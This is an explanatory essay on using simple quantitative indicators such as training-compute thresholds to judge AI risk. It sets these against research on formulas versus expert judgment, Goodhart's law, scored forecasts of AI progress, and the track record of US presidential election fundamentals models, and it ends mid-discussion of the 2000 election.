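# Simple quantitative indicators of AI risk and why they can mislead as much as expert judgment

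## What is a parsimonious risk indicator, and what would make it a good one?

A risk indicator is a measured quantity that people use to judge how likely or how serious a harm is. Doctors use the pressure inside the eye as an indicator of glaucoma, and US regulators use a bank's total assets to judge how much damage its failure could do. An indicator is parsimonious if it uses very few variables, often only one. Governments and AI developers want to use such indicators to decide when an AI model needs more scrutiny. The main candidates are the amount of computation used to train the model, its score on a test, and its average error in predicting text.

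Forecasters of US presidential elections tried something similar with fundamentals models, formulas that predict the result mainly from conditions such as economic growth, the president's approval rating and how long a party has held office. They fitted them to a dozen or so past elections, reported close fits, and then often missed by far more than their stated margins of error. Those misses are on record because election results are public. The large harms that AI indicators should warn of have hardly ever happened, so the indicators have almost no comparable track record.

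### From a harm to a rule

Suppose a regulator worries that an AI model will help someone carry out a large cyberattack. Nobody can measure that harm before it happens, so the regulator measures a proxy, something that tends to go with the harm and is easier to measure. AI law has mostly settled on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One Nvidia A100, a processor used for AI, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its rated speed (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 20,000 of them about six months.

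Training compute is a count of operations and has no obvious connection with cyberattacks, but there is a three-step argument for one. First, more training compute tends to lower a model's loss, its average error in predicting text. Researchers have described this relation with formulas called scaling laws. Second, models with lower loss tend to be more capable at practical tasks. Third, more capable models tend to pose greater risk, partly because they are more useful to attackers and partly because more people come to rely on them.

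None of these three relations is perfect, as Heim and Koessler stress, and the imperfections compound. In an invented example, suppose each step had a correlation of 0.8 with the next (1 would be a perfect straight-line relation and 0 none at all), and compute and risk were connected only through these steps. The correlation between compute and risk would then be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5, and compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk. The last step is probably the weakest in practice, because the harm a given capability does depends on how many attackers there are, whether AI helps them more than it helps defenders, and how well institutions cope.

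A threshold is the value of an indicator at which a model's treatment changes, such as 10²⁶ FLOP. A trigger is a rule that requires a stated action once a model crosses the threshold, such as the developer notifying the government. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) puts both into a single definition, but it helps to separate them because the same threshold can be sensible with one trigger and foolish with another. A duty to notify is a light burden and easy to lift if the model turns out to be harmless, while a ban on release is a heavier one. Heim and Koessler therefore want crude proxies to trigger only light, provisional requirements, and would use compute as a first filter to decide which models get a proper examination. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise argues that compute should not determine whether a risky activity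 may go ahead.

Compute is a crude indicator of risk, but a regulator needs more from an indicator than closeness to the harm. Bommasani and colleagues list three other criteria: how early the quantity becomes known, how easily people can agree on its measurement, and whether outsiders can check it. Compute does well on the first two, because a developer can use established methods to estimate it before training from the planned size of the model and its data. Outsiders may be able to check it too, if the companies that run the data centres cooperate. Indicators that track risk better tend to be harder to measure in time. The number of people who use a model is arguably closer to the harm, but nobody knows it until after release, when it is too late to require precautions during training. Tests of dangerous capabilities are closer still, but experts disagree about which of them to trust.

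### Misses and false alarms

An indicator can err by failing to flag a harmful case (a miss) or by flagging a harmless one (a false alarm). The table below uses invented numbers for 200 AI models, 10 of which would cause serious harm, with a threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful (10) | 6 caught | 4 misses |
| Harmless (190) | 14 false alarms | 176 left alone |

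Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP flags more models. Suppose it now catches 9 of the harmful ones and misses only 1, but false alarms rise from 14 to 56. The indicator is no better, since the regulator has only traded misses for false alarms. Of the 45 extra models flagged, 3 are harmful and 42 are not, so the trade is worthwhile if the benefit of catching one harmful model outweighs the harm of 14 false alarms.

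Medicine, airport security and aircraft inspection face the same trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates it with breast cancer screening. In its example, a radiologist who acts when the probability of cancer is at least 5 per cent finds 80 of every 100 cancers and alarms 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2 per cent finds 95 of the cancers but alarms 50 of the healthy women. Because the scores of sick and healthy people overlap, moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other. Reducing both requires evidence that separates the two groups better.

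Swets and colleagues also show that the best threshold depends on the base rate, which is how common the harm is among the cases examined. If the error rates in the table stayed the same but the harm were rare, with only 1 model in 1,000 harmful, the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP would produce roughly 120 false alarms for every harmful model it caught. A regulator may still want that threshold if the harm is bad enough, but should expect nearly every flag to be a false alarm.

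### Fitting a line to past cases

Filling in such a table with real numbers, or building a formula, requires past cases with known outcomes. The simplest formula is a straight line. An election forecaster plots each past election as a point, with economic growth along the bottom and the governing party's share of the vote up the side, then finds the line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points. Two numbers, called coefficients, set the line's height and slope. Each further variable adds another coefficient.

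Forecasters usually report two figures on how well the line fits. R-squared compares the line with the laziest possible forecast, which is to guess the average every time:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the line) ÷ (sum of squared errors of the average)

If past results typically lay 5 points from their average but only 2 points from the line, R-squared is 1 − 4/25, or 0.84. The standard error is the typical distance between the results and the line, here about 2 points of the vote. It is more useful than R-squared to anyone who has to act on a forecast, because it suggests that the next result should usually fall within about 4 points of the prediction. That holds only if the next election resembles past ones and the line reflects a real pattern.

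The second condition fails more easily than one might expect. *Description, prediction and causation*, a review of research methods in developmental psychology, recounts a simulation in which a researcher generated 51 columns of random numbers for 100 imaginary cases and used 50 of the columns to "predict" the remaining one. R-squared came out at 0.60, even though there was nothing to predict. This is called overfitting. The formula matched chance patterns in past data, so it fits those data better than it predicts new cases. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) points out that when there are as many variables as cases, the fit is perfect whatever the data are. The shorter the record, the fewer variables it takes to approach that limit.

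The remedy is an out-of-sample test, which checks a formula against cases not used to build it. The textbook section *Evaluating forecast accuracy* suggests holding back about a fifth of the data for this. Publishing a forecast before the event is stricter, because the forecaster cannot adjust the formula afterwards. Out-of-sample results are nearly always worse than the original fit, and R-squared can even fall below zero on new cases, meaning that guessing the average would have done better. According to *Designing for Prediction* (2026), even a carefully built formula cannot, on average, explain more of the variation in new cases than its variables explain in the population as a whole.

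The standard reason for preferring parsimony is to avoid overfitting. A formula with few coefficients has less room to match noise, so whatever it does match is more likely to be real. But a short formula may also leave out something that matters. *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a trade-off between variance, the error that comes from sensitivity to noise, and bias, the error that comes from a wrong or missing assumption. Parsimony lowers variance, but it lowers total error only if the simplifying assumptions are roughly right.

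The argument has weaknesses. In one demonstration that Dubova and colleagues reproduce, a curve with about a thousand adjustable terms predicts nearly as well as a curve of the correct simple form, while a curve with about twenty predicts badly. More complexity therefore doesn't always worsen prediction, although it is still unclear how well such large models carry over to entirely new settings. Counting variables also doesn't measure how flexible a formula is, because a curved formula with a single coefficient can trace almost any pattern, including the outline of an elephant. And a formula can look short only because its author discarded the other variables tried. When the researcher in the random-number simulation kept just the four best of the 50 useless columns, R-squared was still 0.18, and the result appeared very unlikely to be chance under the usual statistical test.

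### Goodhart's law

An indicator can also fail because people react to it. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 discussion of monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone uses it to try to control something.

 

Goodhart (2006) kept the same wording three decades later in *The ECB and the Conduct of Monetary Policy*. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised the best-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." More precisely, a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people are rewarded or penalised based on it.

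Goodhart's law came from monetary policy. Central banks believed that the amount of money in an economy predicted total spending, and many of them adopted its growth rate as a target. Goodhart (1992), in *The Objectives for, and Conduct of, Monetary Policy in the 1990s*, recalls that economists produced many equations for this relation, which then collapsed, most notoriously where the authorities had made the measure their target. He attributes the collapse mainly to financial innovation, as banks began to pay market interest on more kinds of deposit, and adds that some economists had exaggerated how reliable the equations were to begin with. The case therefore combines pressure on the measure, overfitting, and a changed relation, meaning a shift in the link between indicator and outcome after someone has set the formula or threshold. Goodhart also thought that officials overreacted when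 they decided that money growth contained no useful information.

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later separated four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, only some of which require anyone to misbehave. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the mildest, the regressional form, with a basketball team that picks players on height alone. Height correlates imperfectly with skill, so the tallest candidates will not be the best ones. In the extremal form, the relation between proxy and goal holds over the ordinary range but breaks down beyond it, which is a natural worry about AI models larger than any before them. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes the other two. In the causal form, changing the proxy does not affect the goal, because the proxy never caused it. In the adversarial form, people deliberately game the proxy.

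El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the damage from optimizing a measure depends on how the gap between the measure and the goal is distributed. If very large gaps are common enough, pushing the measure ever higher can become useless for the goal or even harm it.

Companies have a strong reason to game a rule that applies to them. If crossing a threshold brings audits and delay, a developer gains by building the most capable model that stays just below it. Heim and Koessler argue that compute is harder to game than most indicators, because with given methods a developer who cuts compute also cuts capability, whereas a developer could lower a benchmark score without making the model much weaker. An election forecast imposes no duty on voters, and they gain nothing by proving it wrong. A president does have a reason to raise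 economic growth before an election, but if that growth wins votes, the formula still works. So when an election formula fails, the cause is almost certainly overfitting or a change in the relation between its inputs and the vote. An AI threshold can also fail because the relation between the indicator and risk changes, or because developers find ways around it.

### Where the number comes from

People set thresholds in three ways. One is to fit the number to past outcomes, as in the statistical rules that Swets and colleagues describe for cancer and violent behaviour. This requires many cases in which the harm occurred and many in which it did not. The method can overfit, but its users can find out how often it is wrong by testing it on cases that weren't used to fit it.

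Another way is to have experts choose the number. A regulator might pick 10²⁶ FLOP because it believes that no existing model is dangerous but that much larger ones might be. This number isn't fitted to data, so it can't be overfitted. But it also has no R-squared, standard error or count of misses, and its reliability depends entirely on the regulator's belief.

The remaining way to set a threshold is to match today's leading systems. The EU's AI Act relies on this method when it defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. In mid-2024 Heim and Koessler put the leading models at between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. A threshold at that level selects new and poorly understood models, which are sensible to examine, but it measures novelty rather than harm. It also goes out of date quickly. Training compute for notable models had been growing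 about fourfold a year, and at that pace the frontier rises tenfold in about twenty months. A regulator who leaves the threshold fixed will soon be examining ordinary models, but repeatedly raising it may exclude models that are just as dangerous as they were before.

A figure such as 10²⁵ FLOP looks equally exact whether it is based on a thousand recorded cases, a committee's opinion or a quick look at the current market leaders. Only the recorded cases would give a regulator a measured error rate, and AI regulators do not have them. A precise number may itself have been chosen by judgment, so it may not deserve more trust than the judgment it replaces.

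## When have simple formulas beaten expert judgment?

A regulator who rejects a crude indicator usually has to rely on expert judgment instead, which may not be an improvement. Experts have rarely beaten even very crude formulas when researchers have compared the two directly.

The psychologist Paul Meehl collected the first comparisons of formulas with expert judgment in his 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He found about 20 studies in which a formula and professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, predicted the same outcome, such as a student's grades or whether a former prisoner would reoffend. The formula did at least as well as the professionals in every study, according to Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996).

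In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each of 3,000 men paroled in Illinois, such as age and type of crime, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. In 1943 Theodore Sarbin used a formula to predict college freshmen's grades from two numbers, an aptitude test score and the high school record. The college's counsellors had both, plus personality tests, an eight-page questionnaire and an interview with each student. They predicted women's grades as well as the formula did, and men's grades less well.

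The largest review, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), covered 136 studies of health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. In Grove and Meehl's summary of the same data, the formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies (47 per cent) and the professionals in 8 (6 per cent), with no clear difference in the other 64. A difference counted as clear if it was at least about as large as that between 50 and 60 per cent of cases correct. The professionals had all the formula's information and more in most of the studies, and never had less. Their training and experience made almost no difference. The eight studies in which they did better had nothing obvious in common, so chance and the extra information may explain those results.

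These advantages are modest. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners, found only "somewhat greater accuracy" for statistical methods. But even matching experts' accuracy counts in a formula's favour, since a formula usually costs less than a panel of experts.

### Why careless weights work

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that it hardly matters how much weight a formula gives each fact. He took data from earlier studies, put all the variables on a common scale, and compared the human judges with three kinds of formula. The first used weights fitted to past cases, and the second gave every variable the same weight. The third used random weights, which he and Bernard Corrigan drew 10,000 times for each study, fixing only the direction so that, for example, a higher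 test score always counted in a student's favour. The table gives the correlation between the predictions and the outcomes.

| Prediction | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or neurosis, 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, 90 students (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
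| The same grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings, 111 students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

On average, random weights predicted better than the judges in all four rows, and equal weights did better still. The judges in the two middle rows were graduate students, so those rows are weak evidence about experienced experts. The 0.19 in the last row comes from a real admissions committee, although Dawes could compare its ratings for only 23 of the 111 students.

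The explanation is partly arithmetic. Suppose a formula adds up M variables on a common scale, each with a correlation of r with the outcome and c with one another. The correlation between their sum and the outcome is then:

M × r ÷ √(M + M(M − 1) × c)

With three weak variables, r = 0.3 and c = 0.2, the sum's correlation with the outcome is 0.44. The sum predicts better than any single variable because some of the noise in each cancels out. Moderate changes to the weights have little effect. If X and Y are unrelated, for example, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.8. Entering one of the three variables backwards does far more damage, lowering the correlation from 0.44 to 0.19, which is worse than using a single variable correctly.

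Fitted weights help only when there are enough cases to estimate them. Dawes said this takes 15 to 20 cases per variable, and the results in the table fit that reasonably well. Fitting helped with 861 patients and 11 variables, but not with 90 students and 10 variables. By this rule, a dozen presidential elections are too few to fit weights for even two variables.

The closest example to a one-number AI indicator comes from banking. Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to identify the 30 of 60 firms that would go bankrupt within three years. On average, they classified 74 per cent of the firms correctly. Dawes pointed out that the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80 per cent correctly, and that only 9 of the 43 officers did better. He chose that ratio after the outcomes were known, which may overstate its accuracy. The task was also artificial, because half the firms failed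 and the officers knew it, whereas a real lender looks for a few bad loans among many good ones.

### Consistency

If the weights hardly matter, consistency would explain the formula's advantage. A formula always gives the same result for the same facts, whereas professionals often reach different conclusions when they see the same case twice.

Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, then built a formula to imitate each clinician. The formulas did not use the true diagnoses, so they had no information about the patients that the clinicians lacked. Yet 26 of the 29 formulas were more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) think the only plausible explanation is that the clinicians' judgments were noisy.

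Formulas still need experts to choose and observe the variables. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded various features, and then rated overall severity. Their ratings had virtually no correlation with how long the patients lived, but the features they had recorded did predict survival when Einhorn combined them in a formula. Dawes concluded more generally that people are good at choosing variables and knowing whether each one predicts a better or worse outcome, but bad at combining them.

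This limits how much the record supports using a compute threshold. Formulas have their largest advantage in combining variables, and a threshold on a single quantity doesn't combine any. It still relies on a person's judgment about which variable to use. A regulator does gain some consistency, since the same threshold applies to every developer.

A formula can beat experts and still predict poorly. When Dawes proposed a formula for graduate admissions, a dean objected that its scores had a correlation of only 0.4 with later faculty ratings, against 0.2 for the admissions committee's, and that "twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that explaining 16 per cent of the variation is better than explaining 4 per cent, and that nobody had shown the rest to be predictable at all. The formula was the better choice, but its predictions were still usually some way off. That may be acceptable in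 admissions, where the college has to fill its places anyway, but less so where a missed case could be a catastrophe.

### When to trust a formula, and when to trust an expert

Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein had studied the skill of fire commanders and nurses. They agreed that intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and the person has had plenty of practice with quick, clear feedback. Some nurses in intensive care units for newborns, who work under both conditions, could spot a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, using signs that weren't yet in the medical literature. People who pick stocks or make long-term political forecasts have neither reliable cues nor that kind of practice. Philip Tetlock's fifteen-year study of political and economic forecasts found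 that experts' long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers.

Formulas outperform people most when cues are weak and noisy. Kahneman and Klein note that the studies in Meehl's tradition have not shown clinicians missing a strong, simple cue that a formula then picked up. People find such cues themselves if they have enough practice and accurate feedback. Formulas can also outperform people in highly predictable settings, such as automatic airport trains, where people fail only because their attention lapses.

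Kahneman and Klein list five requirements for building a formula: confidence in the list of variables, an outcome that can be measured reliably, a body of similar cases, a benefit worth the cost, and a low chance that changing conditions will make the formula obsolete. Consumer lending, where formulas have largely replaced loan officers, meets all five. A bank has many thousands of past loans and finds out which borrowers repaid.

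Catastrophic harm from AI clearly meets only the requirement about cost, since a formula costs little compared with what is at stake. There is no body of past catastrophes to learn from. The outcome is hard to define in advance, and experts disagree about which capabilities matter most. New training methods keep changing what a given amount of computation can achieve, so a formula could go out of date before anyone could check it.

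Experts fail their own two conditions just as badly, so this is not a reason to let them decide instead. Nobody has had practice at predicting AI catastrophes, let alone quick feedback on the predictions. Kahneman and Klein warn that expertise tends to be patchy, and that neither professionals nor those watching them can easily tell where it ends. A researcher who is excellent at predicting whether a training run will succeed may have no skill at predicting what criminals will do with the resulting model. Confidence doesn't help to tell the two apart, since people often feel just as sure of judgments for which they have no skill.

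Dawes did think a formula could be built without any outcome data. Admissions officers might want to predict a student's professional fulfilment decades later, which nobody can measure in time. He proposed listing the things that almost certainly help, such as ability and past achievement, and giving them equal weight. He cited a dispute in Denver over which bullets the police should use. The two sides couldn't agree on the relative importance of stopping an attacker, injuring that person seriously and harming bystanders. The researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman gave the three equal weight, had ballistics experts rate the bullets on each, and found one that was better than the standard bullet on both effectiveness and injury, which the city adopted.

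This is probably the best argument for a formula in AI regulation, but the evidence behind it is weaker than it looks. Every comparison in Dawes's table comes from a field where researchers could observe the outcome, so they knew whether each variable raised or lowered the prediction. In Denver, the ballistics experts understood how bullets behave, and the dispute was over values. With AI, people disagree about the technical facts too. Equal weighting protects a regulator against bad weights, but not against choosing the wrong variables.

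### Experts against the polls

Elections should suit experts better than most political forecasting, because the result is public and arrives on a known date. In *Predicting elections*, Graefe (2018) compared each of 452 expert forecasts of the US popular vote with that day's RealClearPolitics polling average. The forecasts came from 36 experts, mainly American political scientists, and covered the four presidential elections from 2004 to 2016. The RealClearPolitics average is a simple mean of recent polls, with no correction for sample size or a pollster's usual lean.

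The typical expert was 7 per cent less accurate than the polling average, though the absolute gap was tiny, with an average error of 1.6 percentage points against 1.5. The experts did know something that the polls had missed, because in 62 per cent of cases they moved away from the polls in the direction of the true result. But they often moved too far. Counting these overshoots together with the moves in the wrong direction, Graefe found that 56 per cent of the forecasts were further from the result than the polls were.

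The 452 forecasts are a smaller sample than they appear, because they cover only four elections, and experts forecasting the same election tend to be wrong together. The experts beat the polls in 2008, lost to them in 2004, and were about as accurate in the other two elections. Graefe's comparison also shows that formulas don't always beat experts. An average of five fundamentals models missed by 3.2 points, twice the experts' error. The polls had the advantage of measuring how people said they would vote, which is very close to the outcome.

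### Forecasts of AI progress

Researchers can't yet score forecasts of an AI catastrophe, but they have scored many forecasts of AI progress. In 2021 the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest for superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction. They forecast AI scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they underestimated progress, forecasters in a follow-up contest for 2023 did so again, and AI experts underestimated it by even more.

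A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. By 2025 the organisers could score 38 of its 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
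| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Here the experts did better than the superforecasters, the reverse of what happened in Steinhardt's contests, so it isn't clear which group a regulator should prefer. The four failures share a cause, the rapid improvement in language models, so they amount to one large failure. Progress continued afterwards, and *Hurtling through 2026*, a mid-2026 review of one forecaster's predictions, records that several AI systems achieved a perfect score at the Olympiad in July 2026.

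Both groups in the same tournament greatly overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so forecasters don't underestimate all technology. Across all 38 questions, individual participants did no better than two very simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly by luck, because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. A forecast of no change would have missed the jump in AI scores.

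One-year forecasts have been more accurate. In an AI Digest survey, 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored their answers in 2026. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, the median forecast was 40 per cent and the best score was 40.7 per cent. On RE-Bench, which tests machine learning research tasks, the forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. Forecasters overestimated progress on one software benchmark, predicting 88 per cent when the result was 81 per cent.

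Forecasters were less accurate on some questions closer to actual harm. On Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions, the median forecast was 62 per cent and the result was 82. Forecasters also gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. One event that was given a 30 per cent chance proves little by itself, but many respondents had argued that models wouldn't give novices meaningful help with such weapons, and that turned out to be wrong.

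Extending the trend would have helped people forecast Cybench scores, where Epoch AI thinks some ignored the existing trend and reasoned from how hard the tasks seemed. It would not have corrected the forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, for which the median guess was $16 billion and the result was $30.4 billion. Many respondents assumed revenue would grow two- to threefold a year, roughly what they took the trend to be, but it grew nearly fivefold. The respondents follow AI closely, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Officials with more ordinary expectations would probably have been further off.

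Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one to two. Their institute has since announced that several models are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human score dates from a single exercise in 2024. That is a fair objection to the claim of parity, but Cowen's estimate already looks much closer than Silver's.

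Participants in the 2022 tournament also estimated the risk of various catastrophes by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between these estimates and how accurate participants had been on the short-run questions. Such accuracy records therefore give a regulator little basis for deciding whether the more worried or the less worried forecasters deserve more weight.

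## How did election fundamentals models work, and how did they fail?

Economists and political scientists have published fundamentals models of US presidential elections since the late 1970s, usually issuing their forecasts by early September. Most of the models rely on the theory of retrospective voting, which holds that voters judge the governing party on its record and keep it in power when times are good. Campbell (2008), in *Evaluating U.S. presidential election forecasts and forecasting equations*, traces the idea to the journalist Walter Lippmann, who wrote in 1925 of supporting "the Ins when things are going well". The theory implies that the economy should matter, but it doesn't specify which economic measure to use, over which months, or how large the effect should be, so forecasters have to work these out from one or two dozen elections.

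Most of the formulas predict the two-party share, which is one party's candidate's percentage of the votes for the two main parties. An error of 3 points in the share is an error of 6 points in the winning margin.

### Four formulas

Ray Fair, an economist at Yale, published the first version of his vote equation in 1978. It uses no polls at all. PollyVote's *Fair's presidential vote equation* gives a recent form, which predicts the Democratic share. Slightly rearranged, it is:

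V = 48.06 + I × (0.673 G − 0.721 P + 0.792 Z + 0.21) + 2.25 DPER − 3.76 DUR + 3.25 WAR

G is growth per person in the first three quarters of the election year, P is inflation over the 15 quarters before the election, and Z is the number of those 15 quarters in which growth per person exceeded an annual rate of 3.2 per cent. I is 1 under a Democratic president and −1 under a Republican, so a strong economy helps whichever party holds the White House. The remaining terms allow for a president running again, a party that has been in office a long time, and the elections around the two world wars. An extra percentage point of growth raises the incumbent party's predicted share of the vote by about two-thirds of a point. Fair's data begin in 1916, which gave him 27 elections for his 2024 forecast, more than most other forecasters use. He puts the standard error at about 3 points. He has kept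 the same equation since 1992, re-estimating the coefficients after each election.

Douglas Hibbs's Bread and Peace model is much shorter:

Vote share = a + b × (income growth) − c × (war deaths)

Income growth means growth in real disposable income per person over the president's whole term, with recent quarters weighted more heavily. War deaths are those of US troops in foreign wars. Hibbs first fitted the formula to the ten elections from 1952 to 1988, and by 2012 he had data from 15. He deliberately left out polls and approval ratings. In a post-mortem printed alongside Campbell's *Closeness Counts in Horse Shoes, Dancing, and Forecasting*, Hibbs argues that a correlation between what people tell pollsters and how they later vote doesn't explain why they vote that way. He estimates that war deaths reduced the governing party's vote by 9.7 points in 1952 (Korea), 7.4 points in 1968 (Vietnam),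 0.7 points in 2008 (Iraq) and almost nothing in any other election. Almost all the evidence for the coefficient c therefore comes from two elections.

The Time for Change model, by Alan Abramowitz of Emory University, has three inputs: the president's approval rating, economic growth, and whether the president's party has held office for more than one term. It is the least purely economic of these three formulas, since approval ratings come from polls, but it doesn't use polls of how people intend to vote.

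James Campbell of the University at Buffalo does use that question. His trial-heat model takes its name from the polls that ask people which candidate they would choose today. Campbell, in *Forecasting the Presidential and Congressional Elections of 2012*, gives the version he fitted to the 15 elections from 1948 to 2004:

Vote share = 28.16 + 0.46 × (poll share) + 0.59 × (growth − 2.5)

The poll share is the governing party's support in Gallup's early September poll, and growth is the annual rate for April to June. The growth term counts half as much if the candidate isn't the sitting president, because voters give a successor less credit or blame for the economy.

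Campbell (1996), in *Polls and Votes*, shows why a poll needs this treatment. Between 1948 and 1992, the leader in Gallup's June poll won only 7 of 12 elections. The median error of the June polls was 7.3 points, while guessing a tie every time would have given a median error of 4.4. By early September the median error had fallen to 2.9 points. Leads also tend to shrink before election day, so the formula counts each point of support in the poll as slightly less than half a point of the vote. Campbell compared polls from seven dates in the campaign before settling on early September.

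### A forecast worked by hand

In July 2012 Abramowitz (2012) published this equation, fitted to the 16 elections since the Second World War:

Vote share = 47.3 + 0.107 × (net approval) + 0.541 × (growth) + 4.4 if a first-term president is running

Net approval is the percentage of people who approve of the president minus the percentage who disapprove, in Gallup's last June poll. For Barack Obama it was 48 − 46, or +2. Growth is the annual rate for the second quarter, which the government put at 1.7 per cent in late August. The forecast is then:

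47.3 + 0.2 + 0.9 + 4.4 = 52.8 per cent

The same formula often appears in another form. *The Fuzzy Math, and Logic, of Election Prediction Models* (Strategy and Campaigns, 2011) starts it at 51.7 and adjusts for a party seeking a third term. The two forms agree because 47.3 + 4.4 = 51.7.

In an ordinary year, the forecast depends largely on how long the president's party has been in office, because the model adds a bonus for a first-term president. Without that bonus, Obama's forecast drops to 48.4 per cent, a defeat, and the economy would have had to grow about 8 percentage points faster to make up the difference.

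Abramowitz did not issue the 52.8 per cent forecast. He had noticed that his equation had overestimated the winner in each of the last four elections, and he put this down to growing polarization, which leaves fewer voters willing to switch parties. So he added a variable that applied only to elections since 1996. For Obama, the revised equation works out as:

46.9 + 0.2 + 1.1 + 5.2 − 2.8 = 50.6 per cent

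This matches his August forecast, which appears in Campbell's *Recap* of that year's predictions. Obama received about 51.8 per cent, so the old equation was 1.0 points too high and the new one 1.2 points too low. The polarization term had brought the formula within 0.2 points of the results in 1996 and 2004, but it did not improve the next forecast. One election is a very small test, but presidential elections happen only every four years.

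The political scientist Drew Linzer built his own state-by-state forecasts on Time for Change, using a figure of 52.2 per cent, according to Votamatic's *Evaluating the Forecasting Model* (2012). Three calculations under the model's name thus differed by up to 2.2 points in a single year, which was more than the final error.

### The forecasts from 1992 to 2008

Before the 1992 election, political scientists generally regarded Michael Lewis-Beck and Tom Rice as the leading election forecasters. Their formula predicted that George H. W. Bush would win 57.5 per cent of the electoral college, but he won 31.2 per cent. Fair's model predicted that Bush would get 55.7 per cent of the two-party vote, and he got 46.6 per cent. Abramowitz's model, however, came within 0.3 points, and Campbell's trial-heat model missed by about half a point.

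Jay Greene, a political scientist writing in The American Prospect, asked how anyone could have known in advance which forecast to believe. Abramowitz's formula and Lewis-Beck and Rice's formula used similar inputs and had fitted past elections about equally well, yet they predicted different winners. Lewis-Beck and Rice had advertised that theirs "predicted" 10 of the previous 11 elections, with an average error of 5.6 per cent of the electoral vote. They had used those elections to build the formula, and its error on the next one was 26 points.

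Greene also calculated the margins of error that the forecasters had left out, which were 5 points either way for Abramowitz, 8 for Fair, and 29 for Lewis-Beck and Rice. He concluded that Fair's formula had been consistent with almost any result and so could hardly count as wrong. That is slightly too generous, because Bush's share was 9.1 points below Fair's forecast, outside the 8-point margin. The forecasts may also have done some harm. According to Greene, a Bush insider said the campaign had put off more aggressive tactics because it trusted a formula that showed an easy win.

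In 2000 the forecasters all predicted that Al Gore would win, but their forecasts of his share of the popular vote ranged from 50.8 to 60.3 per cent. He got 50.3. Philip Tetlock, whose study of expert forecasts had found so little skill, called it a "fiasco". Campbell thought this unfair, because the formulas predict the popular vote, which Gore won, and because not all of them had failed. Fair had missed by 0.5 points, Campbell by 2.5 and Abramowitz by 2.9. But Thomas Holbrook had missed by 10, even though his formula, like Abramowitz's, used presidential approval, the economy and time in office. The two had merely measured approval and the economy differently, but their forecasts were 7 points apart.

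Larry Bartels and John Zaller offered another defence in March 2001. They combined 48 formulas and found that the combination implied a close race, so the 2000 election came out "the way it 'should' have" (quoted in Freethought Blogs' *Fundamentals models for presidential elections*, 2012). Combining formulas is a sensible way to avoid relying on a bad one, but Bartels and Zaller did it after the election, when they already knew the result was a near tie.

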